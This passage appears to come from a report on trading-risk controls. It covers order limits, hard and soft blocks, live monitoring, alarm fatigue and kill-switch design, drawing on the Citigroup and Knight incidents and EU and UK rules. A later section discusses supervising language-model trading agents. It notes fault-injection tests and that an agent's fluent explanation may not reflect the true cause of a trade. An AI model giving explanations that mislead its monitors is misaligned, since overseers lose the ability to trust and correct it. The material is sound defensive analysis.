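Soon afterwards, the bank sharply cut its limit per order, to $250 million, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. But 349 orders of that size would still come to about $87 billion, roughly 1,500 times the $58 million basket the trader wanted. To hold such a basket to $4 billion with a limit per stock alone, the bank would have needed a limit of about $11.5 million, which might well block ordinary orders in Europe's largest companies. With a limit per stock, the total allowed grows with each stock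 added, so only a limit on the whole basket caps the total.

On 13 May 2022, eleven days after the misfire, Citigroup gave its London desk a basket limit of $4 billion, the same as New York's. The bank also began applying its block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume to orders sent through its algorithms.

These changes would certainly have stopped the 2022 basket, but they would still allow smaller mistakes. The bank sold only $1.4 billion of shares that morning, and European prices still fell by about 4%. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion would pass the new limit, as would several in a row. An algorithm that sold the shares as fast as possible might do as much harm as in 2022, though one that spread the sales over a whole day would give people hours to notice. To protect against this, a desk needs an exposure threshold covering all its baskets, as well as the limit on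 each basket.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA's February 2026 briefing treats hard blocks as compulsory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or the trading desk can lift it, even with another person's consent. Traders also may not get around a hard block by splitting a rejected order into pieces small enough to pass. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write the limit into the algorithm's code so that nobody can enter a larger order.

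A firm may still want to send a genuine order that its limits have blocked. Article 15(6) of RTS 6 allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, provided that the risk management function verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. ESMA, in somewhat tougher wording, says that traders should not override a hard block without a thorough review of the settings behind it, and that the risk and compliance functions should take part in any change. A firm could reasonably read the two together as allowing the risk function to release one order while the limit stays in place for everything else. That seems safer than changing the settings, which would also affect later orders until someone changed them back.

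Soft blocks use the same measures as hard blocks but at lower levels, so that a trader gets a warning as an order approaches the hard limit. ESMA recommends that overriding one should take active input, such as typing the order's details again. Retyping would have slowed Citigroup's trader down, but it would not necessarily have exposed the mistake, since the trader could have put the right number in the wrong box twice. A prompt to type the expected value of the basket in dollars would probably have worked better, since the trader would have entered 58 million and the software could have compared that with $444 billion. (It would have needed a sound price feed to do so.)

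ESMA also wants staff who monitor live trading to see the soft blocks, and wants an alert raised when several occur in quick succession. This is a sensible precaution against a trader who has stopped reading the warnings, but the alert helps only if someone acts on it.

### Choosing the level

The same limit can be too tight for one share and too loose for another. Suppose a collar blocks orders priced more than 5% away from the previous day's close. If a share's daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%, normal trading will almost never reach the collar, and an order that is badly mispriced for that share can still pass. If the standard deviation is 4% and the changes follow a normal distribution, the price will end the day outside the collar about one day in five, and the collar will block good orders on those days.

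Liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, causes the same problem for limits on size. An order for 50,000 shares is 0.1% of a day's trading in a stock that trades 50 million shares a day, but 50% in one that trades 100,000. A limit set as a percentage of average daily volume adjusts for this, though Citigroup's 95% is generous.

ESMA expects each firm to have a documented method for setting its limits, based on quantitative data. The method should account for liquidity, volatility, price levels, the venue, the type of algorithm and the firm's risk tolerance. It should also consider the full range of signals the algorithm might act on, including those from machine learning and generative AI. This is difficult because nobody can list in advance every signal such a system might produce. A prudent firm will therefore base the limit on the largest position it is willing to hold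 by mistake, rather than on the signals it expects.

Firms have to test the controls before using them, after any major change to an algorithm that contains them, and after an event or market change that casts doubt on them. ESMA considers it good practice to also measure the effect of the firm's orders on prices during the day and adjust the limits as conditions change. But if a collar widens automatically when prices become more volatile, a malfunctioning algorithm that moves prices will widen the collar around its own orders. A firm can avoid this by letting the software tighten limits automatically but requiring a person to loosen them.

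### Who may change a limit

Traders know their market best, but they lose business whenever a limit blocks an order, so limits that they alone control will tend to rise. ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance functions to set and review the controls together, with support from IT. But it allows a desk, or even an individual trader, to set soft blocks if the firm trains them to do it.

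A firm that uses another company's trading system should still help to calibrate the limits, and one that outsources its risk function should keep someone in-house who contributes to them. In the US, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises brokers that let a trading platform set their financial thresholds on its own or that did not understand how a vendor's controls worked.

The FCA's 2025 review of ten principal trading firms found that some had not properly defined or documented who was responsible for their controls. Some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked, which makes it hard for them to challenge a trader who asks for a higher limit.

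A limit that was right when a firm set it can also become wrong over time. Suppose the risk function raises a desk's limit from $50 million to $200 million one afternoon to handle a client's unusually large order. If nobody lowers it again, the next misfire on that desk can be four times as large. FINRA's *Market Access* describes firms that had no policy for changing thresholds during the day, did not require anyone to approve the change or record the reason, and had no way to ensure that a temporary increase ended. FINRA later repeated the finding in almost the same words.

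Citigroup made the same mistake on a larger scale with the control it loosened at the start of the pandemic and never reviewed. The FCA says this control suspended live orders, so it was probably the price control that the bank tightened after the misfire. That control suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived, and the bank cut the threshold to 5%. Even during the misfire, the indices for the worst-hit countries fell by only 7% or 8%, so a 15% threshold would have done nothing for most shares until the damage was well advanced.

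FINRA recommends a set procedure for requesting, approving, reviewing and documenting increases in trading limits, and for returning limits to their original level. Software could do the last step more reliably than people, by ending every temporary increase at a set time unless somebody renews it.

### The cost of blocking good orders

Blocking a genuine order can cost money. The Prudential Regulation Authority's findings on Citigroup include an example from May 2018. A client wanted to move its holdings from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same shares at the day's closing price. One holding was 3,516,027 shares, about one and a half times the average daily volume. The buy and sell orders should have cancelled out, leaving the bank with no risk.

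The exchange did not accept single orders above €20 million, but Citigroup's software did not check for that limit, so the exchange rejected both the purchase and the sale. Staff saw the rejected purchase first, split it in two, and entered an order for 2 million shares in the closing auction with no limit on the price. The second part was too late, and they noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

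Here a limit that worked as designed left the bank with one risky trade instead of a riskless pair. The bank changed its system to check orders against each exchange's limits and split them where necessary. It also stopped traders from sending orders without a price limit unless a senior head of desk approved. The monitoring system had not shown that the two orders belonged together. A firm that blocks one half of a linked trade should normally hold back the other half too.

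Most needless blocks do far less harm, perhaps a few minutes' delay and a slightly worse price. As a rough illustration, suppose a limit stops 200 good orders a year at an average cost of £500. The protection costs £100,000 a year, which is worthwhile if the limit prevents a £10 million misfire more often than once a century. It is hard to know how often such a misfire would happen without the limit.

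Frequent triggers also change how traders behave, which is harder to see. Traders who meet the same warning every day stop reading it, and a desk that often loses trades to a hard block will press for a higher limit. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the results when they review the settings. The count alone is ambiguous, because a limit that has not triggered for a year may be too high, or the desk may have made no mistakes. Firms would learn more by also recording how many blocked orders they later sent unchanged, because most of those were probably genuine.

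### How well firms apply the controls

ESMA has examined this across the EU with the national regulators, in response to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA and NCAs to coordinate supervisory activities on MiFID II pre-trade controls* (2024), the exercise began on 11 January 2024 and covered four areas:

- how firms implement and calibrate the controls, including hard and soft blocks
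- how they set credit and risk limits, and how these interact with the controls
- how they monitor and govern the controls
- what happens when they outsource trading to countries outside the EU

ESMA announced the results in July 2025 in a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025). It reported that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA (2025) gave only the first, favourable half of this finding in an account of its year's work prepared for a European Parliament hearing. Neither the statement nor the 2026 briefing that followed gives any figures on the results, such as the number of firms examined, the share that lacked a hard block or the number whose limits were too loose.

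This is little evidence from an exercise that took about 18 months. "Most" could mean 55% of firms or 95%, and "not always robust" could describe anything from missing paperwork to a missing limit. When ESMA (2026) published the briefing, it also listed pre-trade controls among the areas where national regulators' supervisory practices had diverged, so a limit that satisfied one country's regulator might not have satisfied another's.

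The FCA's review covered fewer firms and was more positive. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and that most had calibrated them to the type of algorithm and the asset class. Many ran the controls at their internal gateway, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm. But the FCA relied mainly on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, followed by data requests and meetings. It did not report sending deliberately bad orders through the firms' systems. Knight's reviewers had also found that the firm's existing controls worked as intended. The trigger counts that ESMA now expects firms to keep would be better evidence if regulators collected them and published the totals.

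## Watching live trading and deciding to intervene

Faulty orders that stay within every pre-trade limit reach the market. The firm then depends on people who watch its orders, recognise that something is wrong and have the authority to stop the algorithm.

### What Article 16 requires

Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time whenever it is sending orders to trading venues. This includes clients' orders sent under the firm's trading code. A firm that trades in several markets or products must look for signs of disorder across all of them.

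The trader in charge of the algorithm must watch live trading, and so must the risk management function or a separate risk control function that the firm sets up for the purpose. The trader knows what the algorithm is meant to do, so they can recognise an order that is wrong but within its limits, as Citigroup's trader did. But traders sometimes cause misfires themselves, and they lose money when they stop an algorithm that was working properly. The risk function has less reason to hesitate, although it knows less about each strategy.

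Under both the EU and UK versions of the rule, the monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. It must also alert staff when one of the firm's algorithms triggers a venue's circuit breaker (an automatic trading halt). The five-second deadline applies only to the software, while staff must act "as soon as possible", which a recital to the regulation qualifies by referring to a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. A firm that takes 20 minutes to respond has therefore broken no numerical limit, though it might struggle to defend the delay.

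The five seconds can also start late. Suppose a system counts orders in one-minute blocks and raises an alert when the count is unusually high. If an algorithm starts sending wrong orders at the beginning of a block, the system detects the high count a minute later and raises the alert up to five seconds after that. The firm could argue that it met the deadline because the "relevant event" was the high count, but the algorithm would already have been sending wrong orders for up to 65 seconds.

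Article 17 adds checks on completed trades. The firm must be able to calculate its exposure, and that of each trader and client, in real time. It must also compare its records with those of its venues, brokers and clearing members, in real time where they supply the data that quickly. This comparison can expose a fault that ordinary monitoring misses, because a screen fed by a faulty internal record will show nothing unusual. Firms also run surveillance for market manipulation, but those alerts may arrive the next day, too late to help stop a malfunctioning algorithm.

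ESMA considers a risk function independent only if it does not report to the trader, has the powers, tools and procedures to challenge the trader, and takes no direct part in the trader's activity. In ESMA's view, an IT department does not qualify because it lacks the means to challenge a trader. IT staff may well be the first to see an error message, as they were at Knight, so they need a quick way to reach the independent risk function.

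RTS 6 lets an outside company do the independent monitoring. This helps a small firm whose founder is also its main trader, because every employee there reports to the person they would have to challenge. But the outside company still depends on the founder for its fee, so the contract should state when the company may act without the founder's agreement.

A risk function that can challenge a trader but must rely on the trader's manager to switch off an algorithm probably satisfies the wording of Article 16. But waiting for the manager would delay the shutdown by several minutes in a fast misfire.

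### Who may stop an algorithm

RTS 6 lets each firm decide who may stop trading, within limits. The firm needs clear lines of accountability for solving problems that monitoring reveals, and it should avoid depending on a single person or unit. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or always be able to reach someone who does. Regulators, venues, brokers and clearing houses must always be able to reach the monitoring staff, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

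ESMA expects written procedures that match the response to the likely disruption. A firm might suspend an algorithm in one share, for one client or altogether, and in the worst case cancel all its orders and leave the market. The table gives one procedure that fits these requirements. "Risk monitor" means the independent employee watching the screens. The times are suggestions because RTS 6 sets none.

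| Signal | Who confirms it | Who may stop trading without asking | Time allowed after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child orders exceed the parent order, or the firm's records disagree with the venue's | Nobody; the mismatch is enough | Trader or risk monitor, for that algorithm | 15 seconds |
| A position is over its limit, or one source sets off a burst of blocks | Trader, by explaining the orders | Risk monitor, for that algorithm, if the explanation is missing or unconvincing | 45 seconds |
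| A venue halts a share the firm is trading, or an exchange calls about odd prices | Risk monitor, by checking the firm's own orders in that share | Risk monitor, for every algorithm trading that share | 1 minute |
| Several algorithms set off alerts, or nobody can identify the source | Duty risk manager | Duty risk manager, for the whole firm; the risk monitor if the manager has not answered in 30 seconds | 90 seconds |

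The first signal needs no confirmation because no sound strategy produces it. An algorithm told to buy 500,000 shares should never buy 500,001. The second can have an innocent explanation, such as a large client order that the desk forgot to mention, so it is worth asking the trader a specific question. A trader can answer "Did you mean to sell $800 million of European shares?" in seconds, but can easily say yes to "Is everything all right?" without checking.

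The last signal is the hardest to act on, as Knight's staff found. Under the procedure above, failing to find the cause is reason enough to stop the algorithm.

Such a procedure often fails because someone is absent. RTS 6 requires a firm's continuity plan to cover staff being unavailable. At Citigroup, a covering desk was watching the screens when the basket went out. Whoever takes over the screens should therefore also take over the authority to stop trading, with a written record of the handover. If a trader does not answer within 30 seconds, the risk monitor should treat that as a missing explanation and suspend the algorithm.

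Outside suppliers can cause the same delay. ESMA wants firms that rent algorithms to be able to suspend them unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or help, so a procedure that begins with a call to the supplier's helpdesk does not meet that standard.

Managers also have to accept needless stops. A risk monitor reprimanded for a false alarm will ask permission before the next stop, even if the written procedure doesn't require it.

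### How much a minute of checking costs

The faulty algorithm in the previous section sent ten $50,000 orders every second, a total of $500,000. The next table shows it running on two imaginary desks, one where staff need a manager's permission to stop an algorithm and one that uses the procedure above.

| Step | Desk that needs permission | Desk where the risk monitor may act alone |
|---|---|---|
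| Alert appears, at the legal deadline | 5 seconds; $2.5 million sent | 5 seconds; $2.5 million sent |
| Somebody starts to look at it | 35 seconds; $17.5 million | 15 seconds; $7.5 million |
| Somebody decides the orders are wrong | 2 minutes 35 seconds; $77.5 million | 45 seconds; $22.5 million |
| A manager agrees | 4 minutes 35 seconds; $137.5 million | Not needed |
| Orders stop | 5 minutes 5 seconds; $152.5 million | 50 seconds; $25 million |

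Even the slower desk stops its orders sooner than Knight or Citigroup did. The faster desk still sends $25 million of unwanted orders, even though everyone on it makes no mistakes. If the alert automatically suspended the algorithm one second after appearing, the total would be $3 million.

Whether to check first or stop first depends on how fast the algorithm trades. Suppose that it costs 1% of the value to flatten the unwanted position, so that this misfire costs $5,000 a second. A two-minute check then costs $600,000 if the alert is real. Suppose also that a needless stop costs $20,000 in lost business. If *p* is the probability that the alert is real, stopping first is cheaper on average when

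*p* × $600,000 > (1 − *p*) × $20,000,

which is true for any *p* above about 3%. Now take an algorithm that sends only $5,000 of orders a second. The same check costs $6,000, and stopping first pays only if *p* is above 77%. It makes sense to give the risk monitor a free hand with fast algorithms and to require a question first for slow ones.

The assumed loss of 1% is probably too low for a large misfire, since Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A higher figure would strengthen the case for stopping first. But a 3% threshold implies that a desk could make about 30 needless stops for every useful one. Few desks would tolerate that for long, and staff would learn that alerts are usually wrong.

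### Why people miss alarms

If a person monitoring risk sees 200 alerts a day and the firm has one serious misfire every two years, they will see about 100,000 alerts between misfires. People respond more slowly, or stop responding, to alarms that are usually false, an effect psychologists call *alarm fatigue*. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a system's output over other evidence. Most experiments on both come from aviation and process control.

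Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, depending on the group. Most people answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true. That pattern may not apply precisely to a trading desk, but it suggests that an alert that is right once in 100,000 times will get very little attention.

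Too many alarms at once can overwhelm the people responding to them. Before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The regulator found that the plant had too many alarms and ranked them poorly, and that its displays did not help the operators understand what was happening.

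Citigroup's 284 alerts appeared far too fast for anyone to read, but they came from a single source, so the software could have combined them into one message giving the trader's name and the total value. A refinery's alarms are harder to combine because they come from many different pieces of equipment.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that warned them when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. On the few occasions when the aid failed to give a warning, students with the aid missed about 41% of the events, while those without it missed about 3%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in roughly two thirds of cases, even though the gauges, which they knew to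 be accurate, contradicted it.

The first result matters for monitoring because people who have an alert system tend to stop looking for problems it does not report, so they miss what the alerts miss. Students have less at stake than traders, and a laboratory task is much simpler than a market. But later work with professional airline pilots in a simulator found the same two kinds of error, so experience at best reduces them.

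*Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) may explain why a capable person fails to notice a broken safeguard. Volunteers did several flight tasks at once while an automatic system looked for engine faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. The difference disappeared when watching the system was their only task. A trader who monitors an algorithm while answering clients and pricing deals is in a similar position to the volunteers who did several tasks. That is a good reason for RTS 6 to require a second person, provided that person isn't also busy with other work.

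These findings suggest grouping alerts by source, which reduces their number without hiding any. Filtering out whole categories is riskier, as Citigroup's second monitoring team found. The monitoring screen should also show what the firm meant to do, such as the intended value of a basket, next to what it is doing, so that staff can compare the two. Firms could also send occasional test alerts and record how long staff take to respond, which would keep them alert, as changing reliability did in the experiment.

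### When the trading signal comes from AI

A monitor can judge a conventional algorithm against its own rules. An algorithm that is supposed to buy when the price falls 1% below its average is faulty if it buys when the price is above the average. Engineers can reproduce the mistake by replaying the data.

Machine learning signals weaken both checks. ESMA distinguishes deterministic technology, which always gives the same output for the same input, from non-deterministic technology, which may not. Language models are often non-deterministic because they pick their words partly at random, so a replay may produce a different trade. A neural network with fixed settings usually gives the same output each time, but its calculation may involve millions of numbers from which no one can read a trading rule. In either case, the monitor cannot easily tell a strange but sound decision from a malfunction.

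The monitor can still judge much without understanding why the model chose a trade. They can see whether the data are fresh, whether the firm has allowed the system to trade this instrument, whether the position is larger than anyone wanted, and whether the system's record of its holdings matches the broker's. These checks require the firm to have written down the boundaries beforehand.

ESMA wants firms to consider such signals both when they first set their pre-trade controls and when they decide how often to recalibrate them. It notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so it relies on two general duties. Firms must carry out an annual self-assessment, which should take the use of AI into account. Compliance staff must also have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. ESMA concludes from this second duty that the algorithms should be explainable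 and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

That second conclusion is hard to act on, because a firm can explain what data a model uses, how it tested the model and what the model is allowed to do, but it can rarely give the reason for a single signal. A language model will readily give a fluent explanation, but the monitor cannot be sure that it describes the actual cause of the trade. Given the evidence on automation bias, a persuasive explanation may make the monitor more likely to let a bad order through.

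### How language-model agents go wrong

An *agent* here is a language model that can take actions, such as looking up prices and placing orders. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested how trading agents cope with faults. They ran the agents on equity market data from the same starting conditions and disturbed one component at a time: the market information, the choice of strategy, the record of holdings or the execution of trades. Small disturbances spread through the agents' later decisions and led to extreme concentration in a few positions, runaway exposure and large losses.

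The record of holdings was a weak point at Knight too. An agent can reason sensibly from a wrong record and still place a bad order, so a monitor who reads only the agent's reasoning will find nothing wrong. Article 17's comparison with outside records would reveal the error, as long as the agent cannot alter either set of figures.

Delay is another source of error. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed 15 trading systems from the academic literature, all based on language models. Every one was delayed while the model produced its answer, and ten were delayed further by communication between agents. According to the review, agents therefore act on old prices, their stop-losses (orders meant to close a losing position) come too late, and trades go through at prices different from those intended. Only five received even partial credit for anticipating a crash. One, Alpha-GPT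 2.0, had people review its research but had no continuous monitoring for anomalies in live trading. These ratings cover published designs, many of them prototypes, so they do not show how often a bank's system would fail.

A model may take ten seconds to reach a wrong conclusion, which gives a supervisor some time to intervene, but less than it appears, because the execution algorithm can then act on that conclusion within milliseconds. The best time to check is after the model has reached its conclusion and before the algorithm acts on it, when there is still only one decision to review.

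Reviewing decisions live becomes difficult with many agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), by the laboratory that built the systems it describes, covers a cryptocurrency market in which 3,505 agents traded their users' real money for 21 days and called the underlying model 7.5 million times. One person could follow a single agent, which made a call about once every 14 minutes. Together the agents made about four calls a second. If each call took 30 seconds to review, the operator would have needed more than 120 reviewers on duty around the clock.

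*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested language models on live market data and found that their results on conventional tests were a poor guide to how well they traded. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four agent designs in live stock and cryptocurrency markets. An agent's design is the software around the model that organises its memory, its appetite for risk and its steps. The design affected results more than the choice of model did, and some designs traded aggressively while others were cautious. A firm should therefore test a change to that software as thoroughly as it would test a new or retrained model.

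Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models may well trade better. But better reasoning would not remove the need for supervision, because the faults in *TradeTrap* came from the information the agents received.

So far, few regulated firms in the UK let agents trade by themselves. In a survey of AI use that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Only 2%, about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as executing trades or initiating payments, even counting planned deployments.

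凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* story, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. This seems to conflict with ESMA's description of AI signals that reach the market without human involvement. The most likely explanation is that the banks and funds mean agents and language models, while ESMA also counts older kinds of machine learning. The survey relies on self-reporting, and the 105 firms are not a representative sample.

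### What the AI rules add

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. ESMA noted in February 2026 that AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside that class, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk systems every year. The few trading systems that deal directly with the public may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

The exclusion has limited effect because RTS 6 already requires live monitoring and a kill switch. The AI Act similarly requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. It also requires that the people in charge be made aware of automation bias. RTS 6 has no equivalent, though its training requirements could easily include one.

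The UK has no AI statute of this kind, and the FCA applies its existing rules. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. It creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Much of the FCA's document is about how firms treat consumers, so a trading desk has to work out for itself how the examples apply.

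The findings on human oversight of AI are the easiest to apply to live trading. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that adding a human reviewer does not automatically reduce risk. The review can turn into box-ticking, and firms can come to rely on it and feel safe while the underlying fault remains. If people often have to step in to prevent bad outcomes, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). Under the same guidance, compliance, risk and audit staff should have the expertise to challenge AI systems and suitable authority to intervene.

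The FCA also found firms that had started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems emerged, these firms had no clear way to escalate them, the National Law Review reports. Other firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

A reviewer who approves all 300 of a trading agent's proposals in a day has probably stopped reading them. The firm can check by measuring how often reviewers reject proposals, how long they spend on each, and whether they catch errors the firm has planted. It should also record the bad orders that reviewers catch, because the FCA said in October that incident reporting must cover significant AI failures and near-misses.

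## Designing the kill switch

Firms and exchanges use the term "kill switch" for controls that block new orders, cancel resting orders (those waiting at a venue for a match), or do both. Closing the positions an algorithm has already built up usually requires separate tools.

### Blocking, cancelling and flattening

Blocking keeps an algorithm from adding orders, but orders already at the venue can still trade, even after the faulty system is disconnected. When CME Group, which runs several US futures exchanges, closes a firm's connection, the firm's resting orders stay live unless it has enabled automatic cancellation, according to CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)*. Without automatic cancellation, the firm has to remove them with the exchange's kill switch, through a separate order-management tool or by telephone.

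Cancelling without blocking has the opposite weakness, because the algorithm can keep sending new orders. The faulty algorithm in the earlier examples sends ten $50,000 orders a second, so it would send another $1 million of orders during a mass cancellation that takes two seconds. A firm should therefore block first and then cancel.

Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires only that a firm be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, on any or all venues. Article 14 requires the firm's continuity plan to include a policy on using the kill switch, a way to shut down the algorithm where appropriate, and alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions.

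In the UK, the PRA's supervisory statement SS5/18 (2018) describes kill-switch controls as manual and automated controls that stop trading or prevent user access, and that need a person to restart trading. Firms should also set out what happens to outstanding orders when they use the switch, and periodically check that it works and how fast it is. A bank subject to both sets of rules therefore needs a switch that blocks trading and cancels outstanding orders. The switch also has to cover trading outside trading venues, because SS5/18 applies to all of a firm's algorithmic trading, including unregulated products such as spot foreign exchange.

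CME Group's *Kill Switch* describes a control that blocks new orders and cancels existing ones. Blocking takes less than a second, but cancelling may take longer. The switch does not cancel mass quotes, the bulk buying and selling prices that market makers send, so a market maker that relied on it alone might go on trading. It also cancels nothing while a market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens, so a firm that spots a mistaken order in those 30 seconds cannot use the switch to withdraw it before the opening.

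Closing positions requires new orders, so it conflicts with blocking them. While CME Group's kill switch is on, the affected connection accepts only the messages that keep it alive, so the firm has to close its positions some other way. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, notes that some kill switches allow orders that reduce risk and block those that increase it.

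A kill switch that still allows risk-reducing orders is useful only if the software knows the firm's true position. If a system has lost track of some sales, it might show the firm owning a million shares when it is actually short three million. The switch would then treat further sales as reducing risk and allow them, though each one would enlarge the short position. The position should come from the venue's or clearing member's records, and the faulty system should not be used to close it. A person should normally choose the pace, since selling a large position in a minute can cost more than the price risk of holding it for an hour.

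### How much to stop

Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm may meet the "any or all" requirement in Article 12 with a combination of switches and procedures that suits its systems, provided that a single decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. The firm does not need a single button that covers every order in every asset class, including its clients' orders.

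Separate kill switches suit a bank whose systems for shares, bonds and currencies came from different suppliers, but stopping all trading then depends on more people. Suppose five systems each have their own switch and operator, and each operator is available 95% of the time. If their absences are unrelated, the chance that all five are available at once is about 77% (0.95⁵). The firm needs deputies, or a way for one person to work all five switches.

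To cancel a subset of its orders, a firm has to know which orders belong to that subset. Article 12 makes this possible by requiring firms to trace orders to an algorithm, trader, desk or client. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a screen that the trading software company built in response to the rule. Users can cancel orders by customer, account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can limit the request to only buy orders or only sell orders.

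Labels for the equipment would help too. Knight's fault began on one of eight servers running the same router. A client label would probably have pointed to the customers whose orders set off the fault, and an algorithm label to the whole router. With a server label, staff could have cut off one machine and left the other seven running.

| Scope of the stop | When it fits | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|
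| One algorithm | A runaway loop with a known source | Little, unless that algorithm hedges other positions |
| One trader or desk | A mistaken basket | The desk's sound orders |
| One connection or server | A faulty router or gateway | Every strategy that shares it |
| One client | A fault in the client's software | The client's other trades |
| One venue | Bad data from that venue | Hedges placed there for positions held elsewhere |
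| The whole firm | Several alerts at once, or no known source | All client business and all hedging |

Exchanges' kill switches differ in which orders they block. Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, lets a member disconnect a single trader, but this also disconnects everyone in that trader's subgroup. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* describes a switch for the American group's futures exchange that blocks orders by firm identifier and product type (futures, options or both). Cancelling open orders is optional. The block ends automatically when the exchange restarts its system for the next trading segment, so a firm that hasn't repaired the fault needs its own block.

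A firm that wants to stop one algorithm at an exchange may have to give it a separate connection or identifier in advance. Even then, a narrow stop can be slower than a wide one. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes stops for a single connection, a trading firm, or a clearing firm and all the trading firms it guarantees. Each connection needs a separate instruction. If an administrator takes ten seconds per instruction, stopping 12 connections takes two minutes, while stopping the whole firm takes ten seconds. If the algorithm misfires fast enough, stopping the whole firm does less damage.

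A switch that can stop a whole firm needs protection against accidental use. CQG's screen requires the user to confirm the request, and FIA wants exchanges to register authorised users and warn them explicitly of the consequences. Citigroup's trader clicked through a confirmation for $196 billion of orders, so users should probably also have to type the name of the algorithm or desk they want to stop.

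### Where the switch should be

| Location | Who operates it | Failure it can survive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the algorithm | Trader | A wrong setting or a mistaken order | Can fail along with the algorithm |
| The firm's gateway | Trader or risk function | A faulty algorithm | Can fail along with the gateway; misses orders sent by other routes |
| The broker | Broker's risk staff | Failure of the client's systems | The broker may not know which orders are hedges |
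| The venue | Firm, clearing member or exchange staff | Failure of the firm's and the broker's systems | Covers only that venue |
| The clearing member | Clearing member's risk staff | A client that cannot or will not stop | May act late and stop everything |

A kill switch that depends on the failed system may not work. Suppose a runaway algorithm has put 10,000 orders in the gateway's queue, and the gateway sends 100 messages a second. A cancellation that joins the back of the queue leaves 100 seconds later, after all the bad orders have gone out. The message limit in RTS 6 can cause a similar problem, because it counts cancellations as well as new orders. An algorithm that has used up its allowance could leave the firm unable to cancel its orders, unless the firm exempts emergency cancellations or sends them by another route.

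The kill switch can also share a fault with the trading software it is meant to stop. If it cancels orders using the firm's own list of open orders, it will miss any order that the list has lost. A mass cancellation at the venue avoids this problem because it uses the venue's order book. If the login system fails along with the trading software, staff will be locked out of both the software and the switch.

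The PRA expects each firm to keep an inventory of its controls that shows where each one sits in the trading system and which other controls it depends on. Reviewers can use the inventory to look for a server, data feed or login that the kill switch shares with the algorithms it is supposed to stop. FIA encourages firms to build their own switches that can target a single trading system, for use by both the trader and the person responsible for risk. It says the switch "may be separate" from the trading application, which seems too weak, since a switch inside the application can fail when the application does.

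FIA also wants exchanges to provide an independent way to see and cancel orders, but a major network failure at the firm could cut that off too. FIA notes that the only mechanical means of cancelling orders left would be *cancel-on-disconnect*, a service in which the exchange cancels a firm's resting orders when it loses contact with the firm's system.

The exchange detects a lost connection when regular messages, known as heartbeats, stop arriving. Under CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, the client chooses the interval. If the exchange receives nothing for longer than that, it sends a test message. If nothing arrives within another interval, it closes the connection and cancels the client's orders. With a 30-second interval, the orders stay in the market for about a minute after the failure. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* also uses two silent intervals but allows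 them to be as short as five seconds, so the orders could be cancelled in about ten seconds.

The same power cut may affect a firm's orders differently on each exchange where it trades. CME Group's service leaves open any orders meant to last beyond the day. Cboe's cancels them if the client has chosen that setting. The Canadian service described in TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect* leaves them open, along with orders for the closing auction.

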